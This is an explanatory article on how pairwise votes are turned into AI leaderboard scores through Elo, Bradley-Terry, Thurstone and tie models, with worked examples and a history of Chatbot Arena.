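# Pairwise comparison and rank aggregation in AI evaluation: Elo, Bradley-Terry, HodgeRank and spectral ranking as measuring instruments

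## From pairwise votes to a score

Pairwise comparison is a way of measuring things that have no ready unit. A *judge* looks at two items and picks the better one, and a statistical method turns many such verdicts into a score for each item. Psychologists and chess federations have long used versions of it, and since 2023 it has become one of the main ways of comparing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge may be a person or another language model instructed to compare the two answers (an *AI judge*). Each verdict is called a *comparison* or *vote*, and *rank aggregation* combines the votes into a single order.

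### Why comparisons and not grades

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a request for a wedding toast or for advice on a difficult email has no answer key, so somebody has to read the answer and judge it. An evaluator could ask readers for a grade from 1 to 10, but two readers who like an answer equally may give it a 7 and a 9. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked users of their site to compare answers because they could not expect so many people to apply the same grading rubric.

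Comparing two answers avoids much of the problem. Suppose that a reader's grade for an answer is the sum of the answer's quality, the reader's leniency and the prompt's ease. When one reader sees two answers to the same prompt, leniency and ease add equally to both grades and cancel in the difference. Removing the prompt's effect matters as much as removing the reader's. In the arena votes that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* catalogues, almost no prompt recurs across pairs of models, so there is no common set of prompts over which to average grades.

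The votes determine only the differences between scores. Adding 50 points to every model's score leaves every predicted result unchanged, so no number of votes can fix where zero lies. Analysts put it wherever is convenient. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero, while Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, mention making all the scores sum to zero instead. Both choices give the same gaps between models.

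So a leaderboard score of 1,500 only describes a model's strength relative to the other models on that board. Three poor models can receive the same votes as three excellent ones, and therefore the same scores. If every model on a board improved to the same degree, the scores would not change. A 1,500 for writing text also can't be compared with a 1,500 for generating video, because the two boards have different competitors and separate zero points.

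A single vote also records which answer the judge preferred, but not by how much. An answer that is better in a small way that every judge notices will win every time. A wide gap between two models' scores therefore means that judges agree on which is better, though the difference they see may be minor.

### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

An *arena* is a website where users compare anonymous models on their own prompts. The largest is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which processes each vote roughly as follows.

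A user types a request, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or press a button for "both are bad". Users who can't decide can keep chatting with both models before voting, though the average conversation in the data of Chiang and colleagues lasted only 1.3 turns. Arena reveals the names after the vote. Chiang and colleagues also searched the conversations for words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" and discarded those that revealed a model's identity, because users who know the brand may vote for it rather than for the better answer.

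Each vote is then converted to a number. The Stanford catalogue codes a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, with no separate value for "both are bad". If an analyst counts "both are bad" as a tie, two useless answers get the same score as two superb ones, and the data no longer include the information about absolute quality that only this option provided.

The next step is a table with a row and a column for each model, where each cell holds the result of one pairing. A model's *win rate* against another is its share of the votes between them, with a tie counting as half. The *margin* is one model's share minus the other's, so a 70–30 result is a win rate of 70% and a margin of +0.40. The table can also be drawn as a network, the *comparison graph*, with the models as points and a link between each pair that has been compared. Two models that have never been compared directly can still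 receive comparable scores if a chain of links joins them. If the graph has two separate pieces, the votes contain no information about how the models in one piece compare with those in the other.

Arena turns the table into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow new and leading models to come up more often than the rest, so the calculation reweights the votes to compensate. In the version Chiang and colleagues describe, a vote counts for less when its pair had a high chance of selection. The April 2026 rules also require at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before a model goes on the leaderboard. There it receives a score, a rank and, since November 2025, a *rank spread*, which gives the best and worst positions compatible with the Arena confidence intervals of all the models.

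### Log-odds, strength and the Elo scale

Publishing win rates alone would be inadequate, partly because an overall win rate depends on the opposition. A mediocre model can have a high win rate if it has mostly faced weak opponents. Win rates also do not add up across comparisons. If A wins 70% of its votes against B, and B wins 70% against C, adding the two leads of 20 points over an even split would put A at 90% against C. If C also won 70% against D, the same method would put A at an impossible 110% against D.

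Odds behave better. A 70% win rate is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.85. In general the *log-odds* of a win rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero for an even contest, it changes sign when the two models swap places, and it has no upper or lower limit. A *strength* is a hidden number that a statistical model assigns to each competitor so that the difference between two strengths equals the log-odds of a win:

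ln( *p*(i beats j) / *p*(j beats i) ) = θ(i) − θ(j)

or, solved for the probability,

*p*(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(i) − θ(j)))).

This equation makes a fairly demanding assumption about judges and models. It places all the competitors on a single line and requires the gaps between them to add up. If A stands 0.85 above B and B stands 0.85 above C, then A must stand 1.69 above C (not 1.70, because the 0.85s are rounded) and win about 84% of the votes between A and C. Judges' actual votes may not fit this pattern.

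Leaderboards seldom print strengths in this form. They multiply them by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant so that the numbers land in the region of 1,000 or 1,500. The result is the *Elo scale*, after Arpad Elo, who devised the rating system that chess players use. On it the formula becomes

*p*(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(i) − R(j))/400)).

A gap of 400 points thus means odds of ten to one. The 400 is a convention carried over from chess. Smaller gaps convert as follows.

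| Gap in Elo points | Log-odds | Win probability of the stronger model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 51.4% | +0.03 |
| 100 | 0.576 | 64.0% | +0.28 |
| 200 | 1.151 | 76.0% | +0.52 |

These gaps are smaller than readers used to exam marks tend to think. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51 votes in 100, and a model 100 points behind still wins more than a third. Differences near the top of a leaderboard are usually small. When Hays and colleagues looked at Arena in early 2026, the first-ranked model was winning 58% of its votes against the twentieth, a gap of about 56 points.

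### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started collecting votes on Chatbot Arena in April 2023, under a research collective called LMSYS. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It was incorporated as Arena Intelligence Inc., with the brand name LMArena, in April 2025 according to The Next Web (2026). McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that it had a million monthly visitors at that point. The company began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and shortened its brand name to Arena on January 28, 2026.

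Arena has grown quickly since then. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of the firms whose models Arena ranks are also its customers, and researchers have disputed how much model makers can raise their own rankings.

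The 82 million votes cover images, video, web search and programming as well as conversation. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for the text leaderboard, which descends most directly from the original. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula above, Carbon should win 51% of the time against Argon and 55% of the time against the fifteenth-place model, which had 1,493 points.

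The 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, so the average pair has only about 102 votes. The votes are spread very unevenly across pairs because Arena retires old models, so a model retired in 2024 never faced one added in 2026. Two such models can be ranked relative to each other only through chains of comparisons with other models.

Other evaluators have copied the design for narrower purposes. MedArena admits only clinicians, who put their own medical questions to two randomly chosen models. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models from 1,571 of these clinicians' preferences, or about 24 for each possible pair. Its Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings correlated at 0.95. On Design Arena, people vote on websites and other visual work by competing models. The investment research firm Sacra estimated that it had about 5.3 million users in August 2026. Arena itself runs separate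 leaderboards for searching the web and for building websites, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new entries in October 2026. Arena has also begun to use measures other than votes for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. It records whether they completed the task and how often they made things up.

### Three models and 300 votes

An invented example shows where aggregation becomes difficult. Voters compare three models, A, B and C, in every pairing. Each pair receives 100 votes, close to the average on Arena's text board, and there are no ties. Each row of the table gives the votes one model won.

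| | against A | against B | against C | Total wins (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| **B** | 30 | – | 70 | 100 |
| **C** | 60 | 30 | – | 90 |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, and B beats C by the same margin. But C beats A by 60 to 40, so the preferences form a *cycle*. The last result might be luck, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give 60 or more heads about 3% of the time. Suppose, though, that further votes confirm all three results.

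This can happen even when every judge ranks the models consistently. If 40% of the judges rank them A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B, then 70% place A above B, 70% place B above C, and 60% place C above A, the same percentages as in the table.

On the Elo scale, a 70–30 result is a gap of 147 points and a 60–40 result is a gap of 70. The first two results together place A 294 points above C, but the third places A 70 points below C. Any three scores must therefore misstate at least one pairing, and scoring methods differ in how they distribute the error among the pairings.

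Counting wins ranks the models A, B, C. Dropping the narrowest result, C's victory over A, gives the same order. But most judges prefer C to A, so anyone choosing between just those two would have good reason to take C, which is ranked last. No model beats both of the others. The order from counting wins also depends on each pair having the same number of votes. If the site had collected 300 votes between C and A, with the same 60–40 split, C would have won 52.5% of all its votes, B 50% and A 47.5%, and ranking by overall win rate would have reversed the order.

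Real leaderboards face the same choice of method, but with hundreds of models instead of three. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that when researchers applied four ranking methods to the same crowdsourced votes, the results could differ with the method and how they implemented it. For A, B and C, all 300 votes are in and nobody disputes the count, but it is still unclear which model should come first, or whether the votes contain a ranking at all.

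## Elo ratings: updating after every comparison

In the Elo system, every model starts with the same rating, often 1,000, and after each vote the winner takes points from the loser. The winner takes more points when the result is more surprising. Chatbot Arena ranked language models this way from its launch until December 2023.

### The update rule

Before a vote between A and B, the ratings give A an *expected score* E, which is its win probability by the Elo-scale formula. The actual score S is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. The surprise is the difference S − E, and both ratings move in proportion to it:

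R(A) ← R(A) + K(S − E)
R(B) ← R(B) − K(S − E)

The step size K is the most that one vote can move a rating. With K = 32, when two models have equal ratings, the winner takes 16 points from the loser. A model rated 400 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.91, so it gains 3 points for winning and loses 29 for losing.

The rule looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the logistic model of strengths. Let *p* be the probability that A wins, given the strengths θ(A) and θ(B). The log-likelihood of a vote is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the result that occurred:

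ℓ = S ln *p* + (1 − S) ln(1 − *p*)

When θ(A) rises, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). Applying the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂θ(A) = S(1 − *p*) − (1 − S)*p* = S − *p*,

and the derivative for θ(B) is the same with the opposite sign. To make the observed vote more probable, one should therefore raise A's strength in proportion to S − *p* and lower B's by the same amount, which is the Elo update. Mathematicians call this procedure stochastic gradient ascent, and engineers train neural networks with a version of it. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, identified K as the learning rate. On the log-odds scale the step is K/173.7, or 0.18 for K = 32. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. Arpad Elo's original system used the normal curve, for which the update is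 a close approximation.

Elo updates the ratings once after each vote and never uses that vote again, whereas maximum likelihood fitting, covered in the next section, finds the strengths that best explain all the votes together.

### The same votes in a different order

Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 with K = 32. If A wins, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A's expected score in the rematch is now 0.546, so a loss would lower its rating by 17.5 points, to 998.5. If A instead loses first and then wins, it ends at 1,001.5, even though its record is still one win and one loss.

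Three points hardly matter, but the effect grows when similar votes arrive together. Take the 300 votes between A, B and C from the previous section, and suppose that the site collects them one pairing at a time, in blocks of 100. To leave out luck within a block, enter each vote as the block's average result, for example 0.7 for A against B. With K = 32, a hundred votes are enough to bring the gap between the two models in play to the 147 or 70 points that their pairing alone implies. The final ratings are:

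| Order of the blocks | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–A | 946 | 1,037 | 1,017 | B, C, A |
| B–C, C–A, A–B | 1,074 | 927 | 998 | A, C, B |
| C–A, A–B, B–C | 1,056 | 1,046 | 898 | A, B, C |

Each model finishes last once. The ratings always fit the latest block of votes, which partly overwrites the effect of earlier blocks. If the votes arrive well mixed, the ratings instead stay near 1,023 for A, 1,000 for B and 977 for C.

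### Choosing K

Elo ratings keep fluctuating however many votes come in, even if the true strengths never change. A win or loss moves even exactly correct ratings, because a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, while the expected score is always somewhere in between. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove that the ratings settle into a stable distribution rather than at fixed values. The centre of that distribution is slightly off the true strengths. Their bounds on the spread and on this offset both shrink with the step size. With a small enough step, the average of the ratings over a long stretch, after discarding the early ones, comes close to the true strengths.

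A smaller K reduces the noise but makes the ratings slower to reach the right level. Szczecinski estimates that the typical error in the gap between two models is about √(173.7 × K) points, and that a rating takes about 8 to 12 times 173.7/K votes to settle.

| K | Typical error in a gap (points) | Votes per model to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 350–520 |
| 16 | 53 | 87–130 |
| 32 | 75 | 43–65 |
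| 64 | 105 | 22–33 |

Halving the error therefore requires cutting K to a quarter of its value and collecting four times as many votes. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to call one competitor better only if the rating gap is at least as large as the typical error, and even then the call is right only about 84% of the time. In the three-model example, A leads B by 23 points and C by 46, so a single pass through the shuffled votes at K = 32 could easily produce a different order.

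The noise from a large K is worth accepting when competitors' strengths change. If a player improves by 100 points, a rating with K = 32 takes about 40 games to make up most of the difference, while one with K = 4 takes about 350.

Some evaluators shrink K as votes accumulate. In *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas, K falls by a constant factor at every step so that the scores settle. But such steps add up to a finite total, so the scores can stop before they reach the right values, and the earliest comparisons count most. Shrinking K more slowly, for instance in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes, avoids this.

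### The warnings of 2023

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) warned early, in *Elo Uncovered*, that these problems affect rankings of language models. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, with the better one winning 51%, 55% or 60% of the time. They then replayed the same votes in up to 10,000 random orders, with K between 1 and 64. The ratings were stable at a 60% win rate, but near 50% they repeatedly crossed, and a single order could leave the weaker model ahead, especially when K was large. Averages over 100 or more orders were stable.

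A small K caused a different error. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, A finished 20 points below B, even when ratings were averaged over 100 orders of the votes. B had gained points by beating C, and A, which met only B, had too few votes to catch up. By Szczecinski's formula, A needed at least 1,400 votes, but it had at most 1,000. With K = 16, A had the highest average rating.

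Boubdir and colleagues then used human votes on answers to 400 prompts. Two Flan models, which split their votes 64–36, kept the same order whatever the settings, but the order of two Dolly models, which split theirs 51–49, depended on the settings. The team advises averaging over at least 100 shuffles and using a small K for closely matched models and a larger one where the difference is clear. They also advise against assuming that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C.

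Shuffling removes the noise caused by the order of the votes, but not the noise from having too few of them. With one vote per prompt, a 51–49 split could easily arise by chance, and more shuffling can't establish which Dolly model is better.

Chatbot Arena had already tried the same remedy. Its team could not find a K that kept the ratings stable and also let new models rise quickly, so it averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. The scores were steady, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they still included the variation between orders. In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, Chiang and colleagues announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model. They had the whole history of votes, so they did not need to process them one by one. Most of the models were also static, so there was no reason to give recent votes more weight. The average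 ratings were very similar under both methods and the rankings almost identical. The intervals improved because they were now wider for new models, whose ratings were less certain with few votes.

The switch also made it more important that each name on the leaderboard referred to one unchanging model. Arena had counted two versions of GPT-4 as one. When it separated them, the older version scored 1,201 and the newer 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older version. The team could not immediately tell whether the model had become worse or the users and opponents had changed.

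### When the votes do not fit the model

The argument so far assumes that one number per competitor and a logistic curve can describe the results. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested this assumption on eight datasets, seven from games and sports and one with 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They fitted the logistic model to half of each dataset, then added variables computed from the other half. If the logistic model were correct, these variables could improve the fit only by chance. In all eight datasets, the improvement was larger than chance would explain.

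The evidence for Chatbot Arena is a little less clear. The first set of added variables had no detectable effect, and only a second set, designed to pick up matchup-specific effects, led to a rejection (p = 0.001). With this many votes, a test can also detect departures too small to matter.

Tang and colleagues next tested how well several methods predict each result from the earlier ones. They compared Elo with Elo2k, which gives each competitor several numbers and can represent cycles, and with a method that records the win rate of every pair. The table gives the average prediction loss for three of the datasets. Lower is better, and always predicting a 50% chance gives a loss of 0.693.

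| Dataset | Games per competitor | Elo | Elo2k | Pair win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo does best on tennis even though tennis results do not fit its model. To explain this, the researchers split a method's total loss into the loss its best fixed settings would have incurred, which is high if the model is wrong, and *regret*, the extra loss from learning those settings along the way. For 129 chatbots, Elo has 129 numbers to learn, while the table of pair win rates has 8,256. Elo's average regret falls at least as fast as √(N/T), for N competitors and T votes, even if the logistic model is wrong or the strengths change. With few games per competitor, regret makes up most of the loss and the simple method does better. Beyond roughly 1,000 games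 each, the richer methods can do better, as they do on Hearthstone.

Chatbot Arena is far past that point, yet Elo remains competitive there. The best Elo2k fit to the full data is barely better than the best logistic fit, so the misfit that the test detected worsens average prediction very little. These results don't justify a fixed K of 32, because Tang and colleagues used a step that shrinks with the square root of the number of games.

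Good average predictions also don't guarantee a correct ranking. In a five-player example from the same paper, player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well against everyone else. But player 2 plays only player 1, who beats everybody 99% of the time, and player 4, whom player 2 beats 70% of the time. Player 3 plays only player 5, and wins 99% of those games. With unlimited data, Elo places player 3 about 640 points above player 2. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the two players' confidence intervals did not overlap, so the intervals did not reveal the error. Fitting all the games at once gives the same wrong order, because the error comes from the logistic curve together with the lopsided schedule.

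### Where sequential Elo is still in use

Many later evaluations have followed Chatbot Arena. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, uses Bradley-Terry because online Elo can be sensitive to the order of votes. Several papers from 2026 report both Elo and Bradley-Terry. For MedArena, Wu and colleagues ran sequential Elo with K = 4 alongside a Bradley-Terry fit. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds Bradley-Terry to sequential Elo for more stable rankings. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models by their jokes, reports Elo with K = 32 as a secondary measure, averaged over 10 shuffles, while Boubdir and colleagues recommend 100.

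*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses current Elo ratings to help choose which pairs of acts a language model judges next. The budget was 1,717 comparisons for 229 acts, so each act appeared in about 15 comparisons. With K = 32 and random pairing, 15 comparisons would move a rating only about halfway to its final value.

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, measured how much noise a fixed K can leave in Elo ratings. Visitors to their site picked the "sloppier" of two AI-written texts, and sequential Elo with K = 32 rated 18 models, using 142 to 181 games per model. The ratings spanned 209 points. They then simulated the same games with 18 identical models and found that 15 of the 18 real ratings lay within the range that covered 90% of the simulated ones. Simulating ten or thirty times as many games left the typical spread at 170 to 173 points. By their estimate,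 a Bradley-Terry fit would have a standard error of about 27 points on the existing games and 8 points after 18,000 balanced comparisons.

Sequential rating makes more sense for people than for language models, because people improve and get out of practice. The game site Board Game Arena uses a modified Elo, while Lichess uses Glicko-2 and Yucata uses TrueSkill, two relatives of Elo that also track the uncertainty in each player's rating. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these sites with Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have language models play one another. A saved version of a language model has fixed weights, so Game Arena periodically refits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. If the software around a language model changes, the updated system enters as a new competitor.

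Elo also suits votes that arrive in a stream, since it needs only the current ratings and a line of arithmetic per vote. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms that must produce a new ranking after every observation, including online and batch versions of Elo. They found Elo consistently reliable at reducing ranking error, although a method based on voting theory did better on Atari game data.

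Commercial chatbots fall between chess players, whose skill changes, and saved models, which stay fixed, because a company can update a chatbot's model without changing its name. After such an update, a fit to the full history of comparisons averages the old behaviour with the new, while sequential ratings gradually move towards the new.

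## The Bradley-Terry model: fitting all comparisons at once

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logistic formula as Elo, but analysts fit it to all the votes at once. The fit finds the strengths that make the full set of results most probable, so the order of the votes does not matter and there is no step size to choose. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with introducing the idea in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

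### The likelihood and its maximum

Let w(i,j) be the number of votes that model i won against model j, and n(i,j) the total number of votes between them. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

ℓ(θ) = Σ w(i,j) ln *p*(i beats j),

where the sum runs over every pair in both directions. The previous section showed that raising a model's strength changes the log-likelihood of one vote at the rate S − *p*, the actual score minus the expected one. Adding this up over all of model i's votes gives

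∂ℓ/∂θ(i) = W(i) − Σ n(i,j) *p*(i beats j),

where W(i) is the model's total number of wins and the sum runs over its opponents j. At the maximum this derivative is zero for every model, so

W(i) = Σ n(i,j) *p*(i beats j).

The right-hand side is the expected number of wins given the strengths. The best-fitting strengths are therefore those that make each model's expected wins equal its actual wins.

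This condition depends only on each model's total wins and the number of votes in each pairing. Given those totals, the scores don't depend on which opponents a model beat. Fang and colleagues mention a related property: of all the tables of win probabilities that reproduce the models' average results, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information about individual pairings beyond those averages.

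When every pair has the same number of votes, the ranking is the order of total wins. If the fit puts model i above model k, then i has a better chance than k against every third model, and a better than even chance against k. With equal numbers of votes, i must then have more expected wins than k, and so more actual wins. In this balanced case, Bradley-Terry gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule covered later, and adds only a scale. When the numbers of votes differ, the fit also adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents.

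### Fitting the three-model example

In the example from the first section, A has 110 wins, B has 100 and C has 90. No formula gives the strengths directly, so software approaches them in steps. One method replaces each strength θ with the positive number γ = e^θ, which turns the win probability into γ(i)/(γ(i) + γ(j)). The condition on wins then rearranges into an update:

γ(i) ← W(i) / Σ [ n(i,j) / (γ(i) + γ(j)) ]

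If every γ starts at 1, the first round gives 1.10 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.90 for C, which puts A 17 Elo points above B. The gap is 21 points after the second round and settles at 23. By symmetry, B ends up 23 points above C. The table compares the votes with the fitted model's predictions.

| Pairing | Actual wins (of 100) | Expected wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 53.3 | +16.7 |
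| B against C | 70 | 53.3 | +16.7 |
| C against A | 60 | 43.3 | +16.7 |

The fit matches each model's total wins exactly. For example, A's expected wins are 53.3 against B and 56.7 against C, which add up to its actual total of 110. But the prediction for every pairing is off by almost 17 votes, and the fit predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, when A actually won 40%. The three errors are equal in size because each model's surplus against one opponent has to cancel its shortfall against the other.

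This is *misspecification*, which means that the data did not come from the kind of process the model assumes. A chi-squared test shows that if the Bradley-Terry model were true, errors this large would occur less than once in 100 million samples. More votes in the same proportions would shrink the scores' error bars but leave the scores and these errors unchanged.

The scores also don't show how well the model fits the votes. Suppose that A had beaten B by 53 to 47, B had beaten C by 53 to 47, and A had beaten C by 57 to 43. These votes contain no cycle, and the model fits them almost perfectly. But the totals are again 110, 100 and 90, so the leaderboard would be identical. A reader needs the results of the separate pairings to tell the two cases apart.

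Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model can be right if and only if the odds in each pairing equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each competitor. The odds around any triangle of competitors must therefore multiply to 1. In the example, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 2.33, 2.33 and 1.5, which multiply to 8.2.

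A cycle always violates this condition, but other results can too. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, all by 70 to 30, the ranking would be obvious, but the product would be 2.33. Some misfit is likely on any large leaderboard. On Arena's text board, the Bradley-Terry model has only 426 free parameters to describe tens of thousands of possible win rates.

### When the fit has a finite solution

A model that has won all its votes has no finite best-fit strength. Its expected wins can equal its actual wins only if every win probability is exactly 1, so the likelihood keeps rising as its strength goes to infinity. For a model that has lost every vote, the likelihood keeps rising as its strength goes to minus infinity.

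The same can happen to a whole group if, for example, every new model won every vote against the old models. The gap between the groups would then be infinite, even if each model had both wins and losses within its own group. Fang and colleagues cite the general rule, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. A unique finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a single tie between two groups satisfies the condition for that division.

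If the comparison graph is in separate pieces, there are infinitely many solutions, because each piece has its own arbitrary zero point.

*Regularisation* avoids both problems by subtracting a penalty for large strengths from the log-likelihood. Arena includes such a term in its extended version of the model, partly to make the solution unique. But the estimates then depend on information that is not in the votes. Suppose that a new model has won 10 votes out of 10 against an opponent whose strength is fixed at zero, and the penalty is λθ²/2. We can tell from the votes only that the gap is probably large, so its estimated size depends on λ. The new model scores 284 points with λ = 1 and 584 points with λ = 0.1.

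If the comparison graph is in separate pieces, applying the same penalty to all the strengths gives each piece an average strength of zero. Ten excellent models and ten poor ones would therefore have the same average score if no votes linked the two groups. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that all the strengths lie near zero. It has little effect on models with thousands of votes and a mixture of wins and losses.

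Even when the graph is connected, the gaps between some models can be poorly estimated. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in the gap between two models partly by their *effective resistance*, a quantity from electrical circuits. Each vote acts like a wire between two models, so two models connected by many short paths have a low resistance and an accurately estimated gap. In the three-model example, the 100 votes between A and C and the 100 between C and B together provide about as much information about the gap between A and B as 50 direct votes would. The bound also has a second term, which depends on how well connected the graph is as a whole.

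### Thurstone's model, and what a single strength assumes

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. In Thurstone's account, the quality that a judge perceives in an item varies randomly around an average μ, and the judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

*p*(i beats j) = Φ( (μ(i) − μ(j)) / s(i,j) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s(i,j) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived qualities. The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same account if the variation has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, in place of the normal one.

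With equal spreads, the choice of curve rarely matters for closely matched models. Thurstone's model also predicts 53.3%, 53.3% and 56.7% for the three-model example. The predictions differ more when results are lopsided. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives C a 1.2% chance against A, and Thurstone's model gives it 0.5%. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note that analysts usually prefer the logistic curve because it allows for more upsets, which fits real data better, and because it is easier to compute.

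Thurstone's general model also allows the qualities of two items to be correlated. Two versions of one chatbot, for example, may do well and badly on the same prompts. If their average qualities differ by half a standard deviation, the better version wins 64% of votes when their qualities vary independently, but 87% when the correlation is 0.9, because most of the variation cancels in the difference. Bradley-Terry gives each item a single strength, so it cannot represent this correlation.

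Ameli and colleagues added such correlations to a Bradley-Terry fit of Chatbot Arena votes. The typical error in a pair's predicted number of wins fell from 29.7 votes to 17.4 on the data used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out data. Across their experiments, adding correlations changed the rankings more than changing the treatment of ties did, even though it barely improved predictions on new data.

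The basic model also assumes that votes are independent, so fifty votes from one user count as much as one vote each from fifty users. The standard theory also assumes that the choice of which models to compare does not depend on their strengths. Arena departs from this when it shows leading models more often. So does Compar:IA, the French government's arena, when it lets users pick the two models themselves, as they did in 19% of the decisive votes that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses. Users may pick models they expect to be good at their task.

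Giving each model a single strength also assumes that its advantage over another model is the same for every prompt and judge. Suppose half of all prompts are about code, and A is 400 points ahead of B on those and level with it on the rest. A then wins 91% of the votes on code and 50% of the others, or 70% overall. That corresponds to a gap of 151 points, although the average of the two gaps is 200. When groups of votes are pooled, the total may not fit the model even if each group fits it perfectly.

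### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, win or loss, but 20.4% of the 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed were ties. Chiang and colleagues used the simplest solution, which is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *What Wins a Vote?* drops ties, leaving 137,293 votes on 116 models. Other methods treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability.

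Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold η. To win, a model has to be better by more than the threshold:

*p*(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(i) − θ(j) − η))).

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after both models' chances of winning. Davidson's model, from 1970, instead sets the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie in the proportions

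γ(i) : γ(j) : ν√(γ(i)γ(j)),

where a larger ν means more ties. In both models, ties are most common between equals.

The choice affects the scale of the scores. Suppose that in 200 votes between two models, one wins 60, the other wins 40, and 100 are ties.

| Treatment of ties | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 35 |
| Dropped | 70 |
| Rao–Kupper | 47 |
| Davidson | 70 |

The 35-point gap corresponds to a 55% share of all votes when ties count as half a win, while the 70-point gap corresponds to the 60% share of decisive votes. Scores from a leaderboard that drops ties are therefore not comparable with scores from one that counts them as half a win.

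The order of the models is less sensitive to how ties are handled. Davidson's model changes the condition on wins so that each model's expected wins plus half its expected ties must equal the actual total. If every pair has the same number of votes, it therefore ranks the models in the same order as counting each tie as half a win. Dropping ties can change the order, because a model that often ties with strong opponents loses credit for those ties.

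Counting ties as half-wins also loses information. Two models that tie in all of 100 votes get the same scores as two that win 50 each, though the judges in the first case saw no difference and those in the second had clear but divided preferences. Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie threshold describes tie rates poorly, since some pairs tie much more often than others with a similar gap in strength. They let the threshold vary from pair to pair, and limited the number of parameters by computing each pair's threshold from a few numbers, or factors, for each model.

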